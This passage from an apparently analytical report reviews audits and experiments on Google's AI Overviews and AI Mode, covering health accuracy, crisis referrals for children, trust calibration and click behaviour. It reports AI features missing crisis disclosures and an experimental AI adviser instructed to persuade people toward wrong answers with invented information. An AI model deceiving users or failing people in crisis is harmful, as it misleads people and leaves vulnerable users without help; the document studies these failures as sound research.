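Agnoli and colleagues classed 720 of the questions as high-risk, either because they described a possible emergency or because a simplified answer could leave out something crucial. The overviews cited no sources for 17.6% of these questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk questions. Much of the difference seems to come from question length. Questions whose overviews cited no sources averaged 74 words, compared with 41 for the rest. Among the short questions, the gap is smaller, at 7.5% for high-risk questions and 4.3% for low-risk ones.

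Google gave a usable overview for 96.3% of high-risk questions and 95.6% of low-risk ones, by the paper's counts. Google says it sets a higher bar for health searches, but in this sample it did not withhold answers to the riskiest questions more often. By contrast, only 27% of health queries produced an overview in the trending searches that Xu and colleagues collected, probably because few of them were full questions.

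### Baby care and pregnancy

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of abstention. In April 2025 the researchers sent Google 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, most taken directly from search logs and the rest reworded from such questions. Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions. In the code of the results pages, the researchers found another 157 overviews that Google had generated and then hidden, about 11% of all it had written. The hidden overviews were off the point much more often (16%, against about 1% of the visible ones), and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google's final check evidently removes some bad answers.

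Hu and colleagues checked the visible overviews for a "safeguard cue", meaning advice to consult a health professional, rather than for accuracy. They found one in 11% of overviews and 7% of featured snippets. These low figures are hard to interpret because, as they acknowledge, there is no agreed standard for when an answer needs such advice. A parent who asks when babies start to crawl does not need it. Such advice was more common in answers to questions about whether something was safe, where between 13% and 21% of overviews explicitly told the reader to consult someone, depending on the wording. The emergency questions in the 2026 audit are a better test, because physicians had decided that the answers needed to urge appropriate care. Overviews did so for 94.9% of those questions.

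The pregnancy audit also compared 322 overviews with the featured snippets on the same page. About a third of the pairs were inconsistent. Most of these conflicts were over numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts, and both numbers may be defensible, as with the storage times for rice. The two answers directly contradicted each other in only 1.8% of all pairs, but in 11% of the pairs that answered yes-or-no questions. Where they contradicted each other, at least one of Google's answers must have been wrong or badly incomplete.

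One conflict concerned whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese. Some feta carries listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage. A company that sorted searches by obvious medical words could easily class this question as cooking.

### Searches from children's accounts

Common Sense Media tested AI Overviews and AI Mode between May and July 2026, using accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. It ran 2,624 prompts on subjects including mental health, history, homework and recent events. On questions with a known answer, such as who holds an office, AI Overviews were right 85% to 90% of the time. That is close to Oumi's result for adults, and the product would look adequate on that measure alone.

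The results for young people in distress were much worse. For each feature, the testers identified 214 prompts that clearly called for a crisis line or a medical referral.

| Prompts that called for help | AI Overview gave it | AI Mode gave it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 77% |
| Drug and alcohol use | 63% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |

Overviews responded appropriately to 71% of explicit statements about suicide and roughly half of the indirect ones. When a tester hinted at suicide while asking how a parent could get into an email account, an overview explained the account settings. Some responses recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had closed in 2023.

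Common Sense Media requires a system to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, and neither feature came close. It gives no calculation for the 95%, but argues that offering help to someone who doesn't need it is harmless, while missing someone who does can be fatal. This justifies a strict limit on misses, but the test is incomplete, because a search engine could pass by displaying a crisis line on every page, which users would soon stop noticing.

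Both features received the organisation's lowest rating, "Unacceptable", meaning it considers them unfit to be children's default source of answers. The rating is designed so that a severe harm occurring with meaningful frequency is enough for the lowest grade, however well the product does elsewhere. Similarly, the aviation rules do not allow an aircraft's other qualities to make up for unreliable hydraulics.

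Parents' and schools' control over a product also affected its rating. Common Sense Media had rated Google's separate Gemini chatbot "High Risk", one grade better, partly because parents must switch it on for children under 13 and schools can block it. But it rated Gemini "Unacceptable" for mental health support despite these controls.

Google's AI Mode, which users have to open, generally did better than its overviews, which appear by default. AI Mode rejected about 80% of questions based on a false premise, such as an invented court ruling, compared with about 50% for overviews. One reason is that AI Mode uses earlier messages in a session, while overviews treat each search separately. If default features need stricter error limits than opt-in ones, Google's overviews should be the more accurate of the two.

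### Google's reply

Google rejected the findings in a statement to Android Authority (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). The company called the queries "ambiguous and contrived" and said they did not reflect how people use Search. It also said that it could not replicate many of the responses, that its AI answers appear only when it is confident in them, and that parents can turn Search off.

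The complaint about realism is partly justified. Common Sense Media chose the prompts and decided which ones called for help, so 58% is not the share of real children in crisis whom Google would fail. But a rare prompt can still matter, and an explicit statement about suicide is hardly ambiguous. Google's failure to replicate the responses is weak evidence against them because answers vary from one search to the next, and Google, which had seen a draft before publication, said it had already made changes to address some of the prompts.

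Turning Search off is a poor substitute for turning off the AI answers, because the child also loses the ordinary results. Schools face a similar choice under Google's plan to withdraw Search from those that refuse its AI. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) reports that Google will switch AI off for school pupils' accounts unless administrators enable it. According to CNA's *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026), the change will begin in the United States and then extend worldwide, with no date set. A cautious school would want links without an AI answer, and the policy removes that option, though Google may have good commercial or technical reasons for tying Search to AI.

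### Separate limits by topic

These audits are strong evidence against a single error limit for all searches. The physicians' criteria show that even "health" is too broad a category. For each kind of question in HealthBench, the table gives the share of overviews that contained an anticipated mistake. The last column gives the greatest harm a wrong answer can do before the overview becomes worse than ordinary results. It applies the show-or-abstain rule, with a right answer worth 1 and ordinary results worth 0.5.

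| Kind of question | Overviews with an anticipated mistake | Greatest tolerable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency | 13.0% | 2.8 |
| Key details missing from the question | 14.3% | 2.5 |
| Task involving health records | 16.4% | 2.0 |
| Advice that depends on the country | 18.3% | 1.7 |
| Explanation that must suit the reader's expertise | 23.7% | 1.1 |
| Uncertain medical evidence | 27.5% | 0.8 |
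| Simple answer may omit something crucial | 35.4% | 0.4 |

The calculation is rough because it treats an overview with one such mistake as entirely wrong and all others as entirely right, and it covers only questions where physicians foresaw a mistake. Even so, a wrong answer to a medical question will often do more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. On these figures, Google should withhold many of the overviews it now shows, starting with those in the bottom rows.

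The top row is a reason not to withhold all medical answers. Overviews did best on possible emergencies, and someone with chest pain may be better off with a prominent instruction to call an ambulance than with ten links. But if a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the error limit is 0.5% when there are useful links below the answer. Overviews failed to urge appropriate care on 5.1% of emergency questions, about ten times that limit.

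Without an overview, the sources people find depend on how far down the page they read. Agnoli and colleagues found that the top five results came from institutions such as the Cleveland Clinic and the NHS somewhat more often than the overviews' sources did, and scored slightly higher on four of six measures of credibility. In the pregnancy audit, social media and shopping sites made up 35% of the ordinary links to the most frequently cited websites, compared with 17% of the links in overviews, but that count included results further down the page. For most medical questions, the first few links are therefore a reasonable alternative to the overview.

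For a child in distress, a list of links can be worse than a mediocre answer. When a tester told AI Mode that they felt like a burden to their family, it returned only links, two of which led to forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts. Common Sense Media recommends instead a fixed panel of verified crisis resources, similar to the one Google already shows for some searches. Such a panel raises the value of the alternative in the formula, so an AI answer would have to be nearly flawless to justify replacing it.

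Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to disable overviews, or refer the reader to a doctor, when a question is too complex or risky. Google would have to identify those questions first, and the examples of feta and the email account show that it would miss some. An imperfect filter would still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, one search in a hundred was high-stakes, and an answer was worth −19 on average for those searches and 0.20 for ordinary ones. Suppose a filter catches 90% of high-stakes searches and wrongly blocks 5% of ordinary ones. Among 10,000 searches, it would block 90 high-stakes ones, avoiding a loss of 1,710, and 495 ordinary ones, giving up a gain of 99.

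A limit by topic also needs someone to enforce it. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the platform and that users have no way to report it. Google has removed some health overviews after press reports, but journalists can test only a few searches. Regular audits in which physicians grade both the overviews and the pages below them would show which topics Google should leave without an overview.

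## Experiments on trust and reliance

A wrong AI answer misleads fewer people if they have learned to doubt the system that produced it. People with calibrated trust rely more on a system that is usually right and less on one that is often wrong. In experiments, people calibrated their trust when they found out promptly whether each answer was right. Without that feedback, they followed a bad adviser about as readily as a good one.

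### Learning whether an adviser is reliable

The most direct test is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a set of four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

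The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. It argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether she switched to its answer.

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question the participant had felt unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time. The third, with 420 students, ended with a question the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. The table shows how many participants switched.

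| Last question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure participants, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure participants, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident participants, with feedback | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Confident participants, no feedback | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

With feedback, the adviser's record made a large difference. Without feedback, chance could easily explain the gap between 38% and 48%.

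Participants had good reason to trust an adviser with a perfect record, but that trust led 67% of them to give up a correct answer. This is evidence that they learned how accurate the adviser was. This learning is also a risk, because the better people are at tracking a system's accuracy, the more readily they will accept the few errors an accurate system still makes.

Greater accuracy still reduces how often people are misled. In the first experiment, unsure participants accepted 71% of false answers from an adviser that had been right half the time and 96% from one that had always been right. If people accepted false answers from a system with a 5% error rate as often as they did from the perfect adviser, about 5% of its answers would mislead them, compared with about 36% for a system that is wrong half the time.

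Participants without feedback did notice some errors. On the first four questions of the third experiment, which they had also answered confidently, they accepted the adviser's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But rejecting bad answers did not make them more suspicious of the next answer, perhaps because nobody confirmed that they had been right.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI adviser mostly starts high and falls when people see it make mistakes. This fits the unsure participants, about nine in ten of whom followed the adviser without feedback. It fits the confident participants less well, because feedback also raised the good adviser's success with them from 38% to 67%.

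In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message giving the adviser's answer without a reason. It persuaded 17% of them on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. An AI Overview usually gives some explanation but does not argue with the reader, so its influence may lie between the two.

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, and all participants received feedback. Participants followed the AI advisers on 83% of questions and the human advisers on 65%. A perfect record raised the rate at which participants followed the AI on the last question from 55% to 90%, but raised the rate for human advisers only from 45% to 51%. The researchers had not said which advisers were AI, but 94% of the people who talked to one guessed correctly, so knowing that an answer comes from a machine evidently offers little protection.

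### Why searchers seldom get feedback

People usually search for things they don't know, so a wrong answer is hard to recognise. They discover some errors quickly, such as a wrong closing time that sends them to a locked door. But the results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and the advice is only one possible cause of a bad result. Someone who reads that a museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986 will probably never discover the error. Searchers therefore get feedback mostly on everyday questions with quick outcomes, and learn little from it about how far to trust an answer about a drug.

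The experiments also made learning easier than it is in real life, because the advisers differed so much in accuracy. A person can come to suspect an adviser that is always wrong after checking one or two answers. If 9% of overviews are wrong, someone who checks five has a 62% chance of finding no error. Telling a 9% error rate from a 5% one takes about 280 checked answers by the usual statistical standards. Someone who learns the truth about one overview a week would need more than five years to check that many, and Google changes the underlying model far more often.

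In other respects, the experiments probably exaggerate how easily people can be misled. The researchers told the adviser to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent false information, which no search company does. They also chose hard questions. Students who tried them in advance got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants had to answer without looking anything up. Five short conversations also cannot show what happens over years of use.

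These results weaken one argument for a stricter limit on default features. The earlier adjustment for readers who don't check was based on the illustrative assumption that chatbot users catch half of all errors. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, people resisted nearly half of the always-wrong adviser's attempts to change an answer they had felt confident about, but only about one in ten when they had felt unsure. If ordinary chatbot users ask mostly about things they are unsure of and resist errors no better than the participants did, they are nearly as exposed to errors as readers of overviews, and misplaced trust is a weak reason to set different limits. But ordinary users can look things up, and how often they do so matters more than how well they argue with a chatbot.

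### Labels, links and marks of uncertainty

People who can't observe a system's accuracy have to judge its answers partly by how they look. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several features of presentation on a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. They collected real AI Overviews for nine searches, including "how often do adults need vaccines" and whether gun control reduces crime. Some participants saw the text as an AI answer and others saw the same text as an ordinary search result. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was, and how willing they were to share it with a friend.

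On average, participants trusted the text less when they believed AI had written it. Trust was higher among people who often used AI and among people with a college degree. These comparisons are between different groups of people, so they do not show that using AI raises trust.

Adding references and links raised trust, even when the links were broken or the model had made them up, and these raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people with less education. Links in a real AI Overview usually lead to an existing page, but the audits found that the page often does not support the claim. A reader has to open the page to find out, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people very rarely click on the sources an overview cites. Links can therefore make an answer more convincing to many people who never use them to check it.

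Li and Aral also coloured parts of some answers to show how confident the model was, with orange for low confidence and green for high. The colouring lowered trust whether the confidence was low or high. This looks discouraging for designers who hope to prevent misplaced trust by displaying uncertainty, but it does not rule the approach out. One version had only orange passages and the other had both colours, so nobody saw an answer marked as confident throughout. Participants also gave each answer a single rating, which would not show whether they had sensibly discounted the orange sentences and still trusted the rest.

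Some answers showed the percentage of users who had supposedly found them helpful. The researchers picked this percentage at random, from 65% to 95% in the positive version and from 5% to 35% in the negative one. High percentages raised trust and low ones reduced it, although the percentages contained no information about the answer.

Li and Aral's participants trusted the same text less when it was labelled as AI-generated. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones, but the advisers wrote their own arguments, and the AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. It seems that an AI label somewhat reduces trust in an answer, and that a fluent, detailed explanation can more than offset this. The outcomes also differed, since Li and Aral asked people for their opinion of a text, whereas Jones and colleagues recorded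 whether people changed their answers.

Li and Aral did not vary the accuracy of the answers, so they could not test whether trust follows accuracy. But their results help to explain what people base their trust on when they have no feedback. A label, a list of links or a popularity score can change trust in a right answer and a wrong one by the same amount. If a warning makes people reject a random tenth of all overviews, and 9% of overviews are wrong, they reject about ten right answers for every wrong one. A clear AI label could improve calibration only if readers responded by checking the doubtful answers instead of believing all of them a little less.

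### Hiding AI Overviews from regular users

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) observed people during their ordinary searches. In January and February 2026, 1,065 American adults installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed each AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 people saw Google as usual, and the rest got AI Mode for every search. More than 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

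Google produced overviews for about 42% of searches. This figure is better evidence of how often people see overviews than the earlier 13.7% and 67%, because it comes from searches people made for their own purposes. However, it covers only American desktop users. If the rate held everywhere, the earlier estimate of 7 million wrong overviews an hour would rise to about 22 million.

| Searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
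|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

Google's AI overviews reduced clicks by 38%. Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8% in a later summary of their revised results. The two groups clicked about equally often when Google produced no overview, as they should if the overviews caused the difference. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the effect reversed when the researchers switched the groups.

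The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews further down made no difference. Google may place overviews lower for certain kinds of question, so moving them down might not restore the clicks, but it would be easy to test.

The fall in clicks is imperfect evidence of reliance. In about 18 of every 100 searches with an overview, the person would have opened a page if the overview had not been there. Some of these people got what they needed, and others may have given up. Either way, they missed a chance to notice any errors in the overview, so overviews reduce the feedback people need to judge them.

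Stated distrust of AI made little difference to how much overviews reduced clicks, so people who say they distrust AI may still stop reading after the overview. Overviews reduced clicks by about 0.19 per search among participants who, before the experiment, had rated their trust in AI-generated information below 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, and by about 0.27 among the rest. That difference could be due to chance. The drop was clearly larger among people who were comfortable with AI tools and among those over 37.

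At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The averages were 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5 both with and without overviews. Trust in AI-generated information did not differ either.

The survey found no measurable benefit to users from overviews, as Radsch concludes, but overviews could still save people time. Participants who saw them clicked less and were just as satisfied. Saving a few seconds might not change how someone rates Google as a whole, especially when more than half of their searches had no overview.

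If the ratings did capture the full value of overviews, the overviews would be worth no more than the ordinary results alone, which is roughly break-even under the rule for showing an answer. But people can report only the harm they notice. Someone who believes a wrong answer may give Google full marks, and counting such errors would push the overviews below break-even. Agarwal and Sen did not check whether the overviews were accurate or whether people came away with the right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the ratings miss more value or more harm.

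### Making people use AI Mode

Two separate large experiments in 2026 required some people to use AI Mode. Agarwal and Sen's registration document, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists the AI Mode group as one of three groups in their trial. In the other experiment, Stephanie Wang, Danaé Metaxa and colleagues studied 1,100 people and published their results in August 2026. The marketing consultant Lazuk (2026) summarises their findings in *Examining New Research*.

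Agarwal and Sen assigned 295 people to AI Mode. Many of them removed the extension, and some installed other software to get the ordinary results back. Across all searches, those who stayed clicked on other websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people with the usual version of Google and 0.64 for people without overviews. They also gave Google much lower ratings, between 2.9 and 3.2 on the three questions about their search experience. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left, so ratings from the full group would have been lower. Agarwal and Sen treat the results as exploratory because of these departures.

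Wang and colleagues also found that AI Mode reduced people's clicks, their satisfaction, their trust in information they found on Google, and their sense of control over the search. Participants complained that AI Mode offered fewer sources and made it hard to reach a particular website. The share using a rival search engine rose by 11.2 percentage points.

The two teams' results on trust seem to differ because they asked about different things. Wang and colleagues asked about information on Google, while Agarwal and Sen asked about AI-generated information in general and found no change in trust among their AI Mode users. When Agarwal and Sen asked about the quality of information on Google, their AI Mode group also gave lower ratings. People apparently blamed the search engine and kept the same opinion of AI.

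This loss of trust suggests that forcing an AI product on people can damage their opinion of it, even when more than a billion people open the same product by choice. It is not evidence of calibration, because neither team set out to compare people who had received right answers with people who had received wrong ones, and being unable to reach a familiar website is annoying however accurate the AI is.

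### Trust that spreads between features

Search pages and phones combine features that differ in reliability. Google may show an AI Overview, a weather forecast and a list of links on one page, and an iPhone displays AI summaries next to unaltered messages. Users with well-calibrated trust would judge each feature separately. Under system-wide trust, by contrast, errors by one feature change how much people trust the others.

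In 2010, the psychologists David Keller and Stephen Rice used a simulated flight task to test whether people trust each automated aid separately or trust the aids as a group. Participants had to keep a cursor on a moving target while they watched several gauges, and automated aids warned them about gauge problems. When one aid was perfectly reliable and another was not, participants merged their trust in the aids and treated the perfect one much like the unreliable one.

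If people judge a search page as a whole, they can trust its less accurate answers too much or its more accurate answers too little. Suppose a user sees weather forecasts that are right 99.5% of the time and overviews that are right 91% of the time. She should rely on an answer only if it is at least 95% likely to be right, the threshold in the earlier example with a useful fallback. If she sees three forecasts for every overview, the average accuracy is about 97%, and she relies on both. If she sees three overviews for every forecast, the average is about 93%, and she doubts both. In either case, she should believe the forecasts and check the overviews.

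If an error in one feature changes how much people trust the whole system, that would be a reason to hold built-in features to a stricter limit, because their errors would do harm that the formula for a tolerable error rate leaves out. A person who catches a chatbot in a mistake can stop using it, but if a wrong notification summary makes her doubt her phone's other alerts, she may ignore a real fraud warning from her bank. Years of good search results could also make people too ready to believe an AI overview. Li and Aral's results are weak evidence against this, since people trusted the same text less when it carried an AI label, but a label may remove only part of the trust carried over from search.

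None of the experiments on search directly tested whether errors in one feature lower trust in the others. Wang and colleagues found that AI Mode lowered trust in information on Google, which is compatible with such an effect, but their AI Mode group had no ordinary results page on which to measure trust in the links separately. A proper test would plant errors in the overviews on a page and measure whether people then trusted the forecasts and links less. Keller and Rice's participants were monitoring instruments in a laboratory and had little time to think about each aid. People reading a search page have more time, and the features differ more obviously, so they may find it easier to judge each one separately.

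### Chosen and built-in assistants

The argument for a stricter limit on default features would be much stronger if people relied on the same assistant more when it was built in than when they had chosen it. None of these experiments tested whether they do. Jones and colleagues assigned everyone an adviser, Li and Aral assigned a text, and Agarwal and Sen changed whether people saw overviews without offering anyone a choice.

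Two other recent experiments used similar settings but also tested something else. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a trial by the *Washington Post* in which 37,561 readers searched the newspaper's website in autumn 2024. The newspaper randomly showed 10,922 of them an AI answer above the usual results. The AI answer was fully a default feature, but the comparison group had no AI.

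*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) measured how much people trusted an AI assistant built into Reddit pages. The researchers varied whether the assistant had one function or three, and whether it gave reasons for its output. The study required participants to install the assistant, so it was neither a default feature nor one they had freely chosen.

Comparing ChatGPT users with readers of AI Overviews would not answer the question either, because the two products give different answers and people who seek out an assistant differ from people who don't. Those who seek one out may be less careful because they are more enthusiastic about AI, or more careful because they are more familiar with its mistakes.

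In a better experiment, researchers would first ask participants whether they wanted a particular assistant, then randomly switch it on for half of them and invite the other half to switch it on themselves. Among the people who had said yes, the two groups would have similar attitudes to AI and, apart from a few who never accepted the invitation, the same assistant. The researchers could then plant the same errors in the answers and count how many each group believed. People might read a built-in answer less critically because it looks like part of the page, or they might overlook a tool's mistakes because they chose it themselves and want to defend it.

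## Browsing records and surveys

In surveys, people's estimates of how often they check AI Overviews differ widely from the rates found in records of ordinary browsing, where no researcher changes what they see.

### A month of Google searches

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, uses browsing data from 900 US adults who agreed to install tracking software on their devices. They visited Google results pages 91,121 times in March 2025. On 10 and 11 April, the researchers saved a copy of each results page and compared its links with the page the person had visited next. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview.

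| What the person did next | With an overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Opened one of the first three sources in the overview | 1% | Not applicable |
| Opened an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining visits, people searched Google again or went to a website that was not on the results page.

At these rates, the average participant saw about 18 overviews a month and opened a cited source once every five or six months. If 9% of overviews are wrong, and people are no more likely to click on sources in the wrong ones, that participant would open a source cited in a wrong overview about once every five years.

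The 1% could be too low because it covers only the three sources that Google displayed on a desktop screen, and a phone may show none until the user taps "Show more". It could also be too high because the records contain only the address of the next page. If the overview and the ordinary results both linked to that page, the researchers could not tell which link the person had used.

The table does not prove that overviews cause people to click less, because Google chooses which searches get one. Somebody who types the name of her bank will nearly always click through to its website, while somebody who asks a question may find the answer on the results page. The researchers adjusted for the length of the search, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained a noun and a verb, and differences between people. After this, the odds of clicking an ordinary result were still about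 half as high when there was an overview. The kind of search also mattered in the adjusted figures, since people who typed a question were more likely to end their session afterwards even without an overview.

The pages were saved up to six weeks after people saw them, so some may also have differed from what they saw. Such errors would mix the two groups and make a real difference between them look smaller.

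Still, overviews probably cause most of the fall in clicks. People clicked through, including to cited sources, on 9% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one, a relative difference of 40%. In the field experiment that hid overviews at random, the difference was 38%.

### What a missing click can mean

When someone sees an AI overview and closes the page, the browsing record doesn't show whether the overview misled them. Four people who search for how long cooked rice keeps could leave the same record even if one read a correct answer, another believed a wrong one, a third ignored the overview and found the NHS advice in the preview text of an ordinary result, and a fourth gave up.

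Survey answers suggest that both trust and distrust can stop people from clicking. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, describes a study by the polling company Ipsos for a British publishers' trade association. About a third of users said they saw no need to click when they completely distrusted the source, and the same proportion said this about a source they completely trusted. The association has an interest in showing that AI reduces the number of visitors to publishers' sites, but this result doesn't obviously serve that interest.

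Clicks are ambiguous too. A reader may open a page because the overview seemed doubtful, left out what she needed, or made her curious about something else.

### How a search company infers success

*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft estimates whether people found what they wanted when it tests a new results page. Trained judges watch video recordings of whole search sessions and decide whether each search succeeded. A model then learns to predict their verdicts from signals Microsoft can record automatically, such as time on the page, scrolling and rewording of the search. Microsoft can then show different versions of the page to randomly chosen users and compare the predicted success rates.

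The judges rated 53.2% of 1,895 searches without a click as successes and 6.5% of 5,009 searches with a click as failures. Microsoft deliberately included many difficult sessions, so the shares in ordinary traffic differ, but these results show that a missing click is a poor indicator of whether a search succeeded. For searches without a click, the model's accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing and 45% for Microsoft's earlier rule.

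The measure cannot detect an error that the user never discovers. The model tends to classify a search without a click as a success if the user spent some time on the results page, did not scroll far and did not reword the query. A user who reads a wrong overview, believes it and leaves fits this description. The judges would probably also call this search a success, because they infer success from behaviour.

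By this measure, a convincing wrong answer can look better than no answer. If the search engine withholds a doubtful answer, the reader may have to scroll, open pages and reword her search, and these actions can look like a failed search.

Suppose readers notice one wrong overview in twenty, as in the earlier example of readers who seldom check. Cutting the error rate from 9% to 5% would spare four readers in every hundred a wrong answer but raise the measured success rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. A company that judged the improvement by this measure alone might decide it wasn't worth the cost.

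Microsoft also tracks how many search sessions each user starts. In 12 experiments where that number changed, the success measure moved the same way in seven, showed no clear change in four and moved the opposite way in one. This is moderately good evidence that the measure reflects something users care about, but people also keep returning to a search engine whose mistakes they haven't noticed.

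Satisfaction ratings are also a poor measure of whether an AI overview is faithful to its sources. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine that asked users to rate its AI overviews from 1 to 5, and had several automatic graders score the overviews. Scores for faithfulness, meaning how well the retrieved pages supported the answer, had almost no correlation with satisfaction (0.03 to 0.08). Scores for relevance to the question correlated more strongly (0.23 to 0.32). Users can judge relevance by glancing at the overview, but they have to open its sources to check faithfulness.

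A high satisfaction rating is poor evidence that an overview is right, but these correlations don't prove that users are indifferent to accuracy. Grading errors would weaken any correlation, and a separate score for correctness correlated with satisfaction at 0.29, although at only 0.07 in a small laboratory study.

### Noticing AI answers, and wanting them

In August 2025, 65% of 5,153 US adults told Pew Research Center that they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, while 17% said rarely or never and 13% were not sure (*Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*). Among under-30s, 62% said they saw them often, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over. Older people may search differently or be less likely to recognise the summaries.

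For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Overall, 54% said they had seen an AI answer to a search in the past week, and 19% didn't know. In France, 29% said they had seen one, although Google had not yet launched AI Overviews there. Some of these people had presumably used other search engines, while others may have mistaken an ordinary answer box for AI.

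In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults whether they "ever read" AI summaries "at the top of a search engine result", and 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% were not sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the same survey, 49% said they used chatbots, so at least 11% of adults read AI summaries but don't use chatbots. Among all adults who don't use chatbots, 45% said distrust of the chatbots' accuracy was a major reason. AI answers shown by default therefore probably reach some people who avoid chatbots because of errors.

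In February 2025, only 21% of the 1,167 US adults surveyed for YouGov's *Should AI-generated search summaries replace traditional search* wanted AI summaries to be the standard way of presenting results. But when the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 people that July whether they would turn the summaries off, only 22% said they would for all searches, while 28% said for some and 25% were not sure. The 28% are a reason to let people turn summaries off for particular topics as well as altogether.

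### Trust and checking

The share of people who say they distrust AI summaries depends partly on the answers a survey offers. In Pew's August 2025 survey, 53% of people who had seen AI summaries had at least some trust in them, including 6% who trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or none. The Reuters Institute found that almost the same share, 50%, trusted them, but it also offered a neutral answer, which between a quarter and a third of people chose. Many of those people might have counted as distrustful in Pew's survey.

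Trust also varies by subject. In April 2025, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,653 US adults about health. Of those who looked up health information online, 63% considered AI-generated health information reliable, but only 8% called it very reliable. By contrast, the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that only 20% of people in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* trusted news in AI answers.

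*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Google and the Ad Council, an American non-profit that makes public-service campaigns, reports a survey of 1,503 US adults from May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents who knew the technology well were more likely to trust its results and also more likely to say that it often made mistakes. Those views are compatible, because a tool can be useful and still need checking. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred advice to check the results.

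According to Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026), nine in ten people who have used AI for medical information say they take steps to check it, but the browsing records show much less checking.

| Source | Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing panel | March 2025 | Visits with an overview that led to a cited source | 1% |
| Annenberg | April 2025 | People who always or often go on to follow links after an AI answer about health | 65% |
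| Kelley and colleagues | May 2025 | People who check AI output at least some of the time | About 75% |
| Reuters Institute | June–July 2025 | People who always or often click links in AI search answers | 33% |
| Merck Manuals | April 2026 | Users of AI for medical information who take steps to check it | 90% |

The surveys count people and the browsing records count visits, so their percentages can differ, but that doesn't fully explain such a large gap. If a third of people clicked at least half the time, and they saw as many overviews as everyone else, at least 16% of overviews would lead to a click on a cited source. The Reuters Institute says its results are broadly in line with web-tracking data, but that is hard to reconcile with the 1%.

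Survey respondents may remember the few times they checked, or describe what they think they should do. They may also check selectively. Many of the Reuters Institute's respondents said they verified answers about health or politics in particular. Someone who ignores the sources for a film's release date but opens them for a drug dose is checking sensibly, even if she rarely clicks. The browsing study does not break clicks down by topic, so it can't show how many people do this.

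People may click links for reasons other than suspicion. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 46% of those who trusted AI search answers always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The institute suggests that people use the links to learn more rather than to verify the answer, or that people who click come to trust the answers because the sources match them. People who distrust an overview may ignore it, which protects them from its errors without any checking.

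The browsing records allow a rough estimate of the share of errors that readers catch. Readers opened a page in 9% of visits. If they catch an error whenever they open a page, and only then, checking would raise the tolerable error rate in the earlier example with a useful fallback from 5% to only 5.4%. The real effect could be larger, since people sometimes recognise an error without clicking, or smaller, since many of the pages they open won't expose it.

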